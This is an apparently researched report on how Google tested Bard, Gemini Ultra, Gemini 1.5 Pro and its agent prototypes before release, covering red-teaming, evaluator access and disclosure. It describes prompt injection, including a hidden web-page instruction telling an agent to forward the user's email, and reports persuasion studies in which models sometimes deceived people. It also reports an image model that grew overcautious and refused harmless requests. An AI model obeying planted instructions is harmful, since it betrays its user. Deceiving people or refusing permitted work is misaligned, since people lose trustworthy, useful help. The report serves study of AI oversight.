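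The Google employees in the forum were frank about Bard's faults. Dominik Rabiej, a senior product manager for Bard, wrote in July that he did not trust a language model's output unless he could verify it independently. Tris Warkentin, a director of product management, said Google had reduced the number of made-up facts "quite a bit since launch" but still had work to do. Google told Alba that such debate was routine in product development. On 19 September the company announced a button that checked Bard's answers against its search results, and Rabiej told the forum that the button would highlight in orange anything that was probably wrong.

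## Gemini Ultra: announced in December 2023, released in February 2024

While Bard's product managers were discussing its faults on Discord, Google was preparing Gemini, the family of models that would replace the one behind Bard. Gemini came in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro for general use, and Ultra, the largest, which Google built to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google announced all three on 6 December 2023 but released only the smaller two that month. It released Ultra on 8 February 2024, 64 days after the announcement, and said it had needed the time for safety checks and further training. Press reports had already given other reasons for Gemini's delays, all from anonymous sources.

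### Smaller versions first

In mid-September 2023, about three months before the announcement, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had given a small group of companies early access to Gemini, citing three people with direct knowledge. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Nears Release of Gemini AI to Rival OpenAI* (2023), which summarised the report, these companies got a relatively large version but not the largest. Google planned to sell Gemini through its cloud service, so the first outside testers were also possible customers.

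Google had told other cloud customers and business partners that they would get Gemini by November 2023. In November, it told them not to expect Gemini before the first quarter of 2024, according to two people quoted in The Information's *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*. Outside developers had already tested smaller versions, but Google was still finalising the largest.

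In early December Pichai cancelled a series of launch events that Google had planned for the following week in California, New York and Washington. Two people told The Information that the public debut would move to January. 9to5Google's *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January* added that politicians and policymakers were among the intended audience. On 4 December The Information updated its story to say that Google would instead hold a virtual preview, possibly that week. Google staff had also spent weeks demonstrating Gemini privately to business partners. These partners learned less than the companies with early access, because the seller usually chooses the questions in a demonstration.

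### What Google promised on 6 December

*Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Gemini Pro would be in Bard that day and available to developers and businesses from 13 December. Google held Ultra back because it was still completing "extensive trust and safety checks, including red-teaming by trusted external parties", and still refining the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

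As part of this process, Google promised early access to selected customers, developers, partners, and safety and responsibility experts. They would experiment with Ultra and give feedback before Google released it to developers and businesses "early next year". Pichai and Hassabis did not say how many people or organisations Google would admit, or when.

Only the experts clearly fit the first of Google's reasons, since customers and other ordinary testers are unlikely to look for severe risks. Hassabis said in an interview for Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* that he expected Ultra to show some new capabilities, and that the testing was also partly meant to find them. Customers and developers could help with that.

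Google made a separate promise about Bard Advanced, a new version of the chatbot that would run on Ultra. Hsiao (2023) wrote in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* that the company was completing safety checks and would "launch a trusted tester program soon", before opening Bard Advanced to more people early in 2024. As with the original Bard, Google gave a rough date for the wider release before the testers had started. "Early next year" was a looser commitment than the "coming weeks" Pichai had promised in February 2023, and left more room for a delay if the testers found a serious problem.

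### Reported reasons for the delay

The Information's articles contain four other explanations for Gemini's delays, each of which came from one unnamed person.

| Reported reason | Source | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The largest model was not finished | A person involved in the work, November | External groups tested a version from December |
| Google was not sure that the model matched GPT-4 | The same person | On 6 December Google reported record results on 30 of 32 benchmarks |
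| Google wanted Gemini in its consumer products before outside developers got it | One person, November | Bard got Pro a week before developers did |
| Gemini did not reliably handle some questions in languages other than English | One person, early December | Google released Ultra's chatbot in English only |

Several other outlets repeated these claims from The Information without confirming them. Choy (2023), in *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI to 1Q 2024*, cited the same two unidentified people as the source for the November delay, and The Decoder's *Google delays cloud rollout of its GPT-4 competitor Gemini* summarised The Information's article. A Google spokesperson told The Information that the company did not comment on "rumors or speculation".

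Part of the second explanation is on the record, since Pichai said in November that Google wanted to release Gemini 1.0 as soon as possible and make sure it was competitive and "state of the art". Only the suggestion that Google might still be short of that standard depends on an anonymous source. 9to5Google gave a more favourable account of the December article, in which sources said that Gemini had matched GPT-4 "in some respects".

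The two sets of reasons mostly do not conflict because they concern different stages of the delay. The reported problems help explain why cloud customers did not get Gemini in November and why Pichai cancelled the events. Google's reasons explain why it held Ultra back after announcing it. The external groups tested a copy of Ultra from December 2023, so if Google was still finalising the model in mid-November, they could not have checked that version in time for a November release. The safety checks may therefore have been unfinished largely because the model was late.

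Google's second stated reason also overlaps with the reported ones. Fine-tuning and RLHF can improve a model's writing, code or answers in Hindi as well as its safety, so "further refining" Ultra could have included work on the weaknesses that The Information described.

The language problem is the weakest explanation for the 64-day gap between announcement and release. The source gave it as a reason for cancelling the events, and Google could have released Ultra in English in December, as it did in February. Google's preference for consumer products is more plausible, although Bard's one-week lead is weak evidence of it. The evidence doesn't show whether Google would have waited for the safety checks if it had finished Ultra by November. Google released Bard against its own reviewers' advice, which is a reason to doubt it, but Ultra was different because Google could put Pro in its products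 while it waited.

### Release to paying subscribers

In January 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) cited a report in The Verge that Bard Advanced would be part of Google One, a paid subscription. Two software developers had found technical clues to the plan.

Google released Gemini Ultra on 8 February 2024 in Gemini Advanced, a paid version of its chatbot, which it renamed from Bard to Gemini (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). Gemini Advanced cost $19.99 a month after a free two-month trial and was available in English in more than 150 countries and territories. Bard had been free, so Gemini was Google's first general chatbot with a release stage for paying subscribers. The price limited demand for a model that was expensive to run.

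Hsiao reported that Google had carried out the safety checks, including external red-teaming, and refined the model with human feedback. This matched both reasons given in December. She did not mention the trusted tester programme or anything the testers had found.

Ultra was clearly Google's most capable model for only a week. On 15 February the company announced a limited release of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much smaller model that performed about as well and cost less to run (Fortune, 2024).

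### Who tried Gemini Advanced before release

Google gave some details of the testing in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the models, which it later expanded. Three sets of outsiders tested Gemini Advanced:

- A "Priority User Program" collected feedback from 120 "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders", through the product itself and, where possible, in long interviews. It covered safety, the chatbot's persona, coding, factual accuracy and how well the features worked.
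- An outside supplier recruited another 50 power users, who tested a range of areas.
- A partner agency recruited people with security backgrounds. They looked for weaknesses in the user interface and tried to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules. They also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to make a model do something it is not authorised to do. Google did not say how many of them there were.

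The Priority User Program is probably the trusted tester programme that Hsiao had promised, although Google never connected the two names. If so, Google had changed the kind of tester it wanted. It had invited 10,000 people to test Bard and stressed their varied backgrounds, but it chose a much smaller group of experienced and prominent users for Gemini Advanced. Such users can describe faults precisely and compare the product with its competitors, and they are less likely to misunderstand it as a beginner would. Some also have audiences, so giving them early access can also serve as publicity.

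Employees again did most of the testing by volume. Tens of thousands of them tried Gemini Advanced in the first 14 hours of dogfooding and produced 100,000 queries or conversations. Google also trained 164 employees from 65 offices in 24 countries to test the product, and they submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations.

The difference in volume matters most for rare faults. Suppose again that one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. If each of the 170 outside users held 20 conversations, the chance that any of them encountered the fault would be about 29%. Among 100,000 staff conversations it would almost certainly appear, probably about ten times. However, Google collected just over 190 survey responses from the employees who took part and interviewed 11 of them, so it probably heard more from each outside user than from each employee.

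### What the external groups could examine

A separate set of outsiders tested the Ultra model itself. Google described them as "a small set of independent external groups", chosen for their expertise in four areas:

- Autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
- Cyber-attacks and cybersecurity.
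- Risks to society, such as stereotyping, political bias and false information.

They used three methods. In a structured evaluation, testers ask the model a prepared set of questions and score the answers consistently, so that they can repeat the test on a later version. Qualitative probing depends more on judgement. For example, a biologist might question the model about a dangerous procedure and assess whether the answers would help a novice. In unstructured red-teaming, testers try whatever attack seems promising and change their approach as they learn how the model reacts. Structured tests are better for measuring how often a known problem occurs, and the other two are better for finding unknown problems.

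Google told each group what to cover, but the groups designed their own methods and questions and wrote their reports independently. Google's experts were available to help. The groups had much more freedom than AI Test Kitchen users had in 2022.

The groups had "black-box" access for "a number of weeks". They could send requests to the model, either through a chat window or in large batches by program, and read its answers, but they could not look inside it. They tested a December version of Ultra, so they had at most about ten weeks if they finished before the release. Google did not give them the model's weights (its learned parameters), the version from before fine-tuning, or the training data.

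Black-box access is a fair way to test what an ordinary user could get out of Gemini, but it is less suitable for finding out what the model is able to do. If Ultra refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and have learned to refuse. Testers with the weights could train the refusals away and ask again. Testers with the training data could check whether it included their exam questions, which would inflate the model's scores.

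Google let the groups that tested the model programmatically turn some safety filters down or off. This helped a little, but the model had still gone through safety fine-tuning, so it could refuse requests even without the filters. Google said it wanted most of the testing to reflect what users would encounter. It also had an obvious reason to keep the weights to itself, since anyone who obtained them could run the model without Google's protections. That is a strong argument against sending the weights to outside groups, but a weaker one against letting them test a version without safety training on Google's own computers.

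In December The Guardian reported that Google was also discussing tests of Ultra with the UK's new AI Safety Institute. Google did not say in its technical report whether the institute was one of the external groups.

### What Google published about the results

The first version of the technical report, from December 2023, had only a short passage on the external groups. In a footnote, Google promised more details before Ultra became generally available. The expanded version describes how Google chose the groups, what access they had and which areas they covered. It does not name the groups, say how many there were or include any of their findings. It also does not say whether their work changed the model or nearly delayed its release.

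Google said much more about its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Ultra solved various entry-level hacking exercises but struggled when it had to explore and plan over many steps. Autonomous agents built on Pro and Ultra were not close to succeeding at most tasks involved in acquiring resources and improving themselves. In persuasion studies, the models sometimes deceived people, but the results were mixed. Experts assessed the models' answers to 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

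Outside experts contributed to one set of published results. They joined Google's staff in simulated attacks, in which the team chose an attacker and a goal and then played that role. These attacks showed that simple tricks could get early versions of the model to comply with requests that promoted violence, self-harm or dangerous substances. Google said the finding had allowed it to reduce the problem in later models. Another round of red-teaming found weaknesses in several areas of Google's safety policy even when the testers did not push hard, and a higher proportion of attacks succeeded when they did. Google gave no percentages for either exercise, whereas the LaMDA researchers had published the share of unsafe answers in their hostile tests.

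Google summarised its own findings on weapons and hacking in a few sentences without revealing anything dangerous, and it could have done the same for the external groups' findings. There are good reasons to keep some results private, because a detailed account of a successful attack can help others repeat it, and some of the groups may have wanted to stay anonymous. But without a summary, readers cannot tell whether the external groups agreed with Google's conclusions, and finding that out is the main reason for having independent testers. Officials may have learned more, since Hassabis said Google would share the results of its external red-teaming with the US government.

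Google also ranked behind most of its competitors on a broader measure of openness. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), published in May, scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclosed about a model. Google's entry, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, scored 47, up from PaLM 2's 40 in October 2023. Tech Policy Press reported that the average rose from 37 to 58 over the same period, so Google went from slightly above average to well below it.

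The score is only indirect evidence about Ultra's testing, because the index also covers matters such as training data and the workers who help build a model, and it measures disclosure rather than the quality of the practices disclosed. But Google did have an opportunity to disclose more. The researchers had searched for information themselves for the first edition, then asked companies to submit their own reports for the second. The 14 companies that took part disclosed enough new information to satisfy an average of 17 more indicators each.

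In April 2025, Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three weeks after releasing a public preview of the model. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have decided to withhold the results until all users had the model. Google said it would publish one fuller safety report for each family of models.

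### The pause in generating images of people

In early February 2024, about a week before it released Ultra, Google added an image generator to its chatbot. Users soon found that it misrepresented the race of historical figures. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported on 22 February that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

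The fault was in Gemini's image generation feature, not in Ultra. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had built the feature on a separate model, Imagen 2, and was pausing only the generation of images of people. He gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But it had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those with a particular historical setting. Second, the model had "over time" become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests, which it treated as sensitive.

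The external groups that tested Ultra can't be blamed for missing this. They examined stereotyping and factual accuracy in a model that answered in text, and the pictures came from another model with its own tuning. Even thorough tests of one component are weak evidence about a product that combines several, and Google could add a feature to the chatbot at any time. Google has not said whether the outside users of Gemini Advanced had the image generator, or who tested the generator before its release.

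More testers would not necessarily have helped either, because the fault was easy to find once somebody asked for the right kind of picture. A more likely explanation is that Google tested mainly for the opposite fault, too little variety. Suppose testers request 100 pictures of doctors, footballers and dog walkers, and count how many sets of results show people of different backgrounds. Tuning the generator to vary its results will raise that score. It will also damage pictures of a medieval European court, but the score will not reflect this unless the test includes such requests. A better test would pair requests that should produce variety with requests that should not, and count failures on both.

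To detect the growing caution that Raghavan described, Google would have needed to repeat the same tests on the final version of the model. If the model changed during development, testers who tried an early version would have seen fewer refusals than the public did.

It is also possible that someone reported the historical errors before the release and Google did not act, as happened with some of the objections to Bard. Raghavan did not mention any testing before the launch in his explanation. He thanked users for their feedback and promised "extensive testing" before Google turned the feature back on.

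The repair may have taken longer than Pichai hoped. In an interview published on 8 May by BNN Bloomberg (2024), he said "We got it wrong" and that Google was retraining the models from the ground up. He expected the feature to return in a few weeks. When the interview was published, Google had kept the feature off for 76 days, 12 days longer than the public had waited for Ultra.

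## Gemini 1.5 Pro: early access to the million-token context window

On 15 February 2024, a week after releasing Gemini Ultra, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold up to a million tokens. Google planned a standard window of 128,000 tokens for general use and let only a limited group of developers and business customers try the full million. It cited speed, computing requirements and user experience as its reasons. Outside experts tested the model's safety separately, and in May people cited their work as evidence in an argument over whether AI companies were using independent evaluators at all.

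### How much a million tokens holds

Konzelmann and Gworek (2024), in *Gemini 1.5*, wrote that the first Gemini models could take in 32,000 tokens at once and that the largest window on any publicly available model was 200,000 tokens. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Our next-generation model*, said that a million-token window could hold over 700,000 words, 11 hours of audio, an hour of video or more than 30,000 lines of code. Hsiao (2024), in *Get more done with Gemini*, later added that it could hold up to 1,500 pages. The columns for the other two windows scale these figures proportionally.

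| | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 90,000 | 700,000 | 1.4 million |
| Pages | 190 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Video | 8 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Audio | 1 hour 24 minutes | 11 hours | 22 hours |
| Lines of code | 3,800 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Google's demonstrations included a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton and 402 pages of Apollo 11 transcripts. At these rates the film needs about 730,000 tokens and the transcripts about 270,000, so neither would fit in the standard window. Many ordinary tasks would fit, such as a recorded lecture that Google used to promote the model in April, which took up about 117,000 tokens.

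### Why Google limited the full window

Google said it was still working to "improve latency, reduce computational requirements and enhance the user experience". Pichai and Hassabis warned early testers to expect longer delays before getting an answer.

The explanation is plausible, because long inputs take disproportionately more computation. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. The rest of the computation grows in proportion to the length. A million tokens is about 7.8 times the standard window of 128,000, so it requires about 61 times as many comparisons. Filling the larger window therefore takes between about 8 and 61 times as much computation, unless the designers have found shortcuts.

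Gemini 1.5 Pro used a "mixture of experts" design, which reduced the computation per token by dividing the model into smaller networks and activating only the most relevant ones for each input. But Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, still described the full window as "computationally intensive". Nikolay Savinov, one of the project's research leads, told Gartenberg that the team had originally planned for 128,000 tokens and that he had suggested a million as an ambitious target. The team had since tested 10 million, which Savinov said was close to the thermal limit of Google's own AI chips.

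Two months earlier, Google had given unfinished safety checks as its first reason for holding back Ultra. It did not link the limit on 1.5 Pro's window to safety. In a separate passage, Pichai and Hassabis said Google had evaluated the model extensively in areas such as content safety and was developing further tests for its new long-context abilities. Some outsiders therefore had the million-token window before Google had finished developing those tests.

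There were two safety reasons for caution. In one demonstration, the model read a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and learned to translate English into it about as well as a person using the same manual. A model that can learn a skill from a document might also learn a dangerous one that was missing from its training. Long files also give an attacker more places to hide an instruction. Google cited neither reason for the limit, even though safety would have made it look better, so its technical explanation is easier to believe.

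### Who got in and what they found

Developers signed up through Google AI Studio, a website for trying Gemini models, while business customers contacted their account team at Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. For developers, the "private preview" was effectively a waitlist. A notice on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 1.5 Pro, a new experimental model from Google DeepMind*, said that demand was high and that people who registered would get an email when it was their turn. The preview was free, and Google did not announce how many people it would admit or how long testing would last.

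Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, described his first few days with the model in *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video*, posted on his blog on 21 February. He found video input more exciting than the size of the context window. Ivers, in *Willison*, a post on another blog, quotes his main example, in which Willison filmed a bookshelf for 20 seconds and got back a list of the books in JSON, a format that other programs can read. At Google's rate of a million tokens per hour of video, the clip used fewer than 6,000 tokens, so one of the best-known results of the preview hardly needed the million-token window that Google was restricting.

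The tests in Every's *I spent a week with Gemini Pro 1.5* relied more on the million-token window. The writer gave the model an entire novel, and it described a scene from the middle in detail. A 100,000-word novel takes about 143,000 tokens, slightly too many for the standard window. The model also read a whole codebase, suggested where to add a new feature and wrote sample code for it.

Both testers published their own accounts. Google then gave one of them, Willison, a few seconds to talk about the bookshelf in *How developers are using Gemini 1.5 Pro’s 1 million token context window*, the opening video of its developer conference in May. Accounts like these probably make a preview look better than it was, since people who got dull results have less reason to write about them.

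They also cannot show how often the model failed. Google's own measure was a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 99% of the time with inputs of up to a million tokens. Finding a planted sentence is much easier than comparing two arguments 500 pages apart, so the score is weak evidence that the model could reason about the whole text.

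### From private preview to two million tokens

By 28 March, Google was starting to let developers use the model from their own programs, according to Willison's *llm-gemini 0.1a1* (2024). On 9 April, 54 days after the announcement, Google opened this access as a public preview in more than 180 countries (Konzelmann and Li, 2024). Willison noted in *Gemini 1.5 Pro public preview* (2024) that the waitlist was gone, but that Europe and the UK did not seem to be included.

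Google had said that a wider release would start with 128,000 tokens, but the public preview came with the full million. Quotas and prices now limited demand. Developers could make 50 free requests a day, at most two a minute, and then paid $7 per million input tokens. A single question about a full window cost about $7, and a follow-up could cost as much again because the model had to process everything a second time.

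On 14 May Google gave Gemini Advanced subscribers the million-token window. The same day, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models* (Velloso and Woodward, 2024) announced that developers and cloud customers could join a waitlist for two million tokens, and that 1.5 Pro would be generally available in June. The waitlist ended 44 days later, on 27 June, when *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2* (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024) announced that the two-million-token window was open to all developers. It also introduced context caching, which lets a developer send a long document once and ask several questions about it at a lower cost.

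Feedback clearly had some effect on the product. Konzelmann and Li described three of the April changes as "top developer requests": standing instructions for the model, a mode that produces only JSON, and more control over when the model calls outside functions. In May Google credited feedback for two more features. All five made the model easier to build with. Google did not say which of them resulted from feedback by people in the private preview.

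### The argument over external evaluators

In May 2024 a new blog, AI Lab Watch, published *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post about testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. It also appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. METR, an independent evaluator, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access to new models since then.

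Companies often reported external red-teaming, but AI Lab Watch argued that this was no substitute for testing by an evaluation team. In red-teaming, several experts usually spent about 10 hours each trying to get dangerous answers from a model. An evaluation team would instead run standardised tests that it had spent about 10,000 hours developing. The blog also wanted evaluators to have more access than users, including a version of the model without filters or safety training and, ideally, permission to fine-tune it. If experts with these advantages could not get dangerous help from a model, users probably could not either.

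*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* did not mention the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a reader quoted a passage about it from Google's technical report in the comments on the LessWrong copy. The external groups worked on much the same terms as Ultra's. They had black-box access to a February 2024 version of the model "for a number of weeks", by chat or programmatically, and could turn the safety filters down or off. The groups came from universities, civil society and business, and they examined societal risks, cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

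Google paid the groups, which designed their own methods. Some tested the model by hand and described what they saw, while others built automated tests and reported numbers. Some worked full-time and others one to three days a week. The groups regularly presented their work to Google's staff, who gave feedback on what to evaluate next. Their feedback probably avoided wasted effort, but it also gave Google some influence over tests of its own product.

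The private preview began on 15 February, so the groups had the February version for at most two weeks before the first developers got the model. They probably did much of their work during the private preview, though they may have finished before the public preview in April.

The post's author apologised and corrected it, thanking Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, for pointing out the omission. In the new version, the author acknowledged that Google had shared both Ultra and 1.5 Pro with outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI Safety Institute, and had published high-level results for 1.5 Pro. The author still objected that both models had been through safety training and that the groups could not fine-tune them, and also wrote that Ultra's testers had worked with the safety filters on, although Google had let some of them turn filters off. Even so, Google compared well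 with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose entries both read "Currently nothing".

AI Lab Watch could show that the public record contained little external evaluation, but its own error showed how easily a search of that record can miss something. Google could show that outsiders had tested 1.5 Pro, but not how good the tests were unless it named the groups or published their reports. The critics had the better argument about access, because 1.5 Pro's testers, like Ultra's, saw only a safety-trained model and could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

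Two commenters offered explanations for why companies shared so little. One had asked an employee of one of the companies, who said external evaluators were very slow and the company was "far better" at finding out what its models could do. The other, who appeared to have worked on METR's tests of Claude, blamed changes to Anthropic's computer systems at the time and said granting access was easy once everything was set up. Both remarks are informal, and only the first gives a lasting reason to keep evaluators out.

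### External testing by 2026

Google's reporting on external testing got worse with Gemini 2.5 Pro before it improved. The model's first model card, in April 2025, did not mention external testing, according to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" 12 days later, without details. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. However, it had told Time magazine that the institute received 2.5 Pro only after its release in March, too late to affect the release decision.

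Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, was much more informative. External groups again chose their own methods, and they tested an earlier version of the model that Google said was similar to the final one. Google compared their findings with its own and used them to decide whether the model had reached a "critical capability level", the point at which it might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. The chemical and biological testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training, but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. The radiological and nuclear testers rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google had published nothing this specific from the external groups that tested Ultra.

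The report did not name the groups. The AI newsletter thezvi objected that readers could not verify who the testers were, and argued that known testers could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts that had tested its models, including Gemini 3, but did not say which findings came from them.

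Deeper access has also become more realistic. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given at least one outside evaluator a model without safety training or filters, so a large developer can provide the access AI Lab Watch had asked for. In May 2026 Google DeepMind signed an agreement with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which will evaluate its models before release. Developers may give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The centre's independence is now in question because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

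In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a trial of AI evaluations inside cryptographically secure environments in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. In principle, evaluators could run secret questions on a model without showing them to the developer, and the developer could keep the model's weights hidden from the evaluators. The developer then could not train the model on the questions, and would have less reason to refuse access for fear of leaks.

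Google still has considerable discretion over when outsiders take part. In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, the policy behind its tests for severe risks, Google promised only to "explore" how to involve independent third parties. On its *Frontier safety* page, which lists versions of the framework up to April 2026, Google DeepMind now says it will involve them "where required or appropriate".

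## Project Astra, Project Mariner and Jules: agent prototypes with outside testers

By the end of 2024, outside testers were trying three Google prototype agents that used Gemini 2.0, the generation after the model whose long context window Google had restricted that spring. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai wrote that such models can think several steps ahead and act on a person's behalf, "with your supervision".

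| Prototype | What it did | Wider access | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Astra | Talked with users about what a camera could see | None, but some features moved to other products | Still a research prototype |
| Project Mariner | Operated websites in the Chrome browser | Subscribers to Google's top plan in the US, May 2025 | Closed on 4 May 2026 |
| Jules | Edited software projects | Public beta, May 2025 | Due to close on 31 December 2026 |

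### How testing an agent differs from testing a chatbot

Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong, which did no harm unless a reader relied on it, but a shopping agent that makes a similar mistake can order the wrong plant and charge the tester's card.

Testers also have to reveal more about their lives. To test a shopping agent, they have to use it on a site where they have an account, with a real address and payment details. To test a camera assistant, they have to point it at their home, office or street. Hassabis (2024), in the same post as Pichai, wrote that Google was exploring ways to stop Astra's users from sharing sensitive information by accident, and that users could easily delete their sessions. Deleting sessions does little for people who walk past the camera, because they have not agreed to take part, may not know about the test, and cannot delete the recording themselves.

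Strangers can attack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Google's security testers had also tried this technique, called prompt injection, on Gemini Advanced, but an attacker can gain more from an agent. Suppose a tester asks an agent to compare suitcase prices, and one shop's page contains white text on a white background telling any AI system to open the user's email and forward the latest message to a certain address. The tester can't see this text, but the model receives it as tokens in the same context window as the tester's request, and may act on it.

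Hassabis said Mariner faced this risk. Google was training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over instructions in emails, documents or websites that might expose the user to fraud and phishing. This training makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out, because the model still has to distinguish the user's instructions from other people's text.

Ordinary testers are unlikely to discover how much of this risk remains, because they mostly visit reputable sites and might not notice a successful attack. Red-teamers can build hostile web pages to test for it, and Hassabis listed external experts alongside trusted testers in Google's approach to safety.

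### Project Astra on phones and prototype glasses

Google first showed Astra at its developer conference in May 2024. In a video, a woman walked around an office, pointing her phone at objects and asking Astra about them. When she asked whether it remembered where it had seen her glasses, it replied that they were on a desk near a red apple. The glasses were also a prototype, and she put them on and continued the conversation through them. The video showed that Astra could do these things but not how often it failed, since Google could have chosen its best recording.

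Trusted testers then used Astra on Android phones. Hassabis wrote on 11 December that their feedback had helped Google understand how a universal assistant might work in practice, "including implications for safety and ethics". He said Google was expanding the programme and that a small group would soon start testing Astra on prototype glasses. He did not say how many people were in either group.

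Google also opened a waitlist that day. Applicants provide "a few details" through Google DeepMind's web page *Project Astra*, which lists no selection criteria or estimated wait. The sign-up was public, but Google chose whom to admit, so the people it admitted were still trusted testers. People who volunteer for an experimental assistant probably like new technology more than most users do. Google could have used applicants' details to balance the group, but it is not known whether it did.

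The December version could switch between languages, use Google Search, Lens and Maps, and remember up to 10 minutes of the current session and more of the user's past conversations. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it could recall details such as phone numbers and lock codes. This kind of memory makes a stolen phone or a successful prompt injection more damaging.

Glasses make the problem of bystanders worse because someone wearing them may seem only to be looking at others, whereas holding up a phone hints to others that they may be on camera. That is a good reason to start with a small group of testers, although Google may also have had few pairs to lend.

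Google later moved screen sharing and video understanding from Astra into Gemini Live, the Gemini app's spoken conversation mode. Astra itself did not become a product. In late November 2026, almost two years after the waitlist opened, Google DeepMind still described it as a research prototype with "a limited number of trusted testers".

Google did bring glasses to market. Izadi (2026), in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, announced on 12 November that customers could order Gemini glasses designed by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster and engineered by Samsung. Rojas (2026), in *Google speeds up Gemini AI ahead of smart glasses launch*, reported that they would go on sale on 10 December. Brown (2026), in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, found them "remarkably polished" but noted that they had no display and faced cultural pushback.

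The retail glasses have a tamper-resistant recording light, automatic face redaction and restrictions on real-time facial recognition to protect bystanders, according to Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026). It is unclear whether Astra's testers prompted any of these. Google already knew about the privacy problem because many people had objected to Google Glass, the camera glasses it sold more than a decade earlier. Testers could have helped more with details, such as whether people nearby noticed the light.

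### The Visual Interpreter and Aira

Google also developed Visual Interpreter, a version of Astra for blind and low-vision people. It worked with Aira, a service whose professional interpreters describe a customer's surroundings over a live video call, and Aira's users and interpreters helped adapt the prototype. Visual Interpreter describes the camera's view as it changes, and uses Google Maps, Photos and Lens to identify objects and places. According to Google DeepMind, Dorsey Parker, a musician with 8% vision, uses Astra on a phone to explore unfamiliar places.

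Factual errors are especially dangerous in this version because blind testers rely on Astra's descriptions and often cannot check them. If Astra mistakes a bottle of bleach for lemonade, a sighted tester can see the mistake and report it, but a blind tester who asked because they could not read the label may drink it.

Google therefore offers the prototype to trusted testers with "live, professional, human oversight". A sighted professional who follows the session can correct a wrong description before the tester acts on it, and can record errors that the tester could not have detected. This is a better check than most of Google's other tests have had, because the professional, unlike Bard's hurried raters, can compare the description with the scene.

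Human oversight has limits. If the prototype misreads a pedestrian signal, the overseer may not notice and speak in time. Each session also needs a professional, which makes the programme hard to expand. And if Google later released the Visual Interpreter without overseers, successful supervised sessions would not show that it was safe to use alone.

The programme has its own waitlist for people who would "benefit from this experience", so it selects testers by need, much as Google's earlier accessibility programme did with Action Blocks. Google DeepMind was still inviting people to join the waitlist in late November 2026.

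### Project Mariner's move from one tab to ten tasks

Mariner began as an experimental Chrome extension. It interpreted the pixels on the screen and the text, code, images and forms on a web page, then typed, scrolled and clicked to complete a task. It succeeded on 83.5% of tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites. Hassabis acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate.

The first trusted testers worked under two main limits. Mariner could act only in the browser's active tab, so testers had to watch it instead of doing something else, as Slashdot's *Google Unveils Project Mariner* (2024) pointed out. It also needed the user's final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as buying something. According to Slashdot, however, Mariner could not complete purchases, accept cookies or agree to terms of service at all. The two accounts differ on whether Mariner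 or the tester completed the purchase, but in both the tester decided whether to buy.

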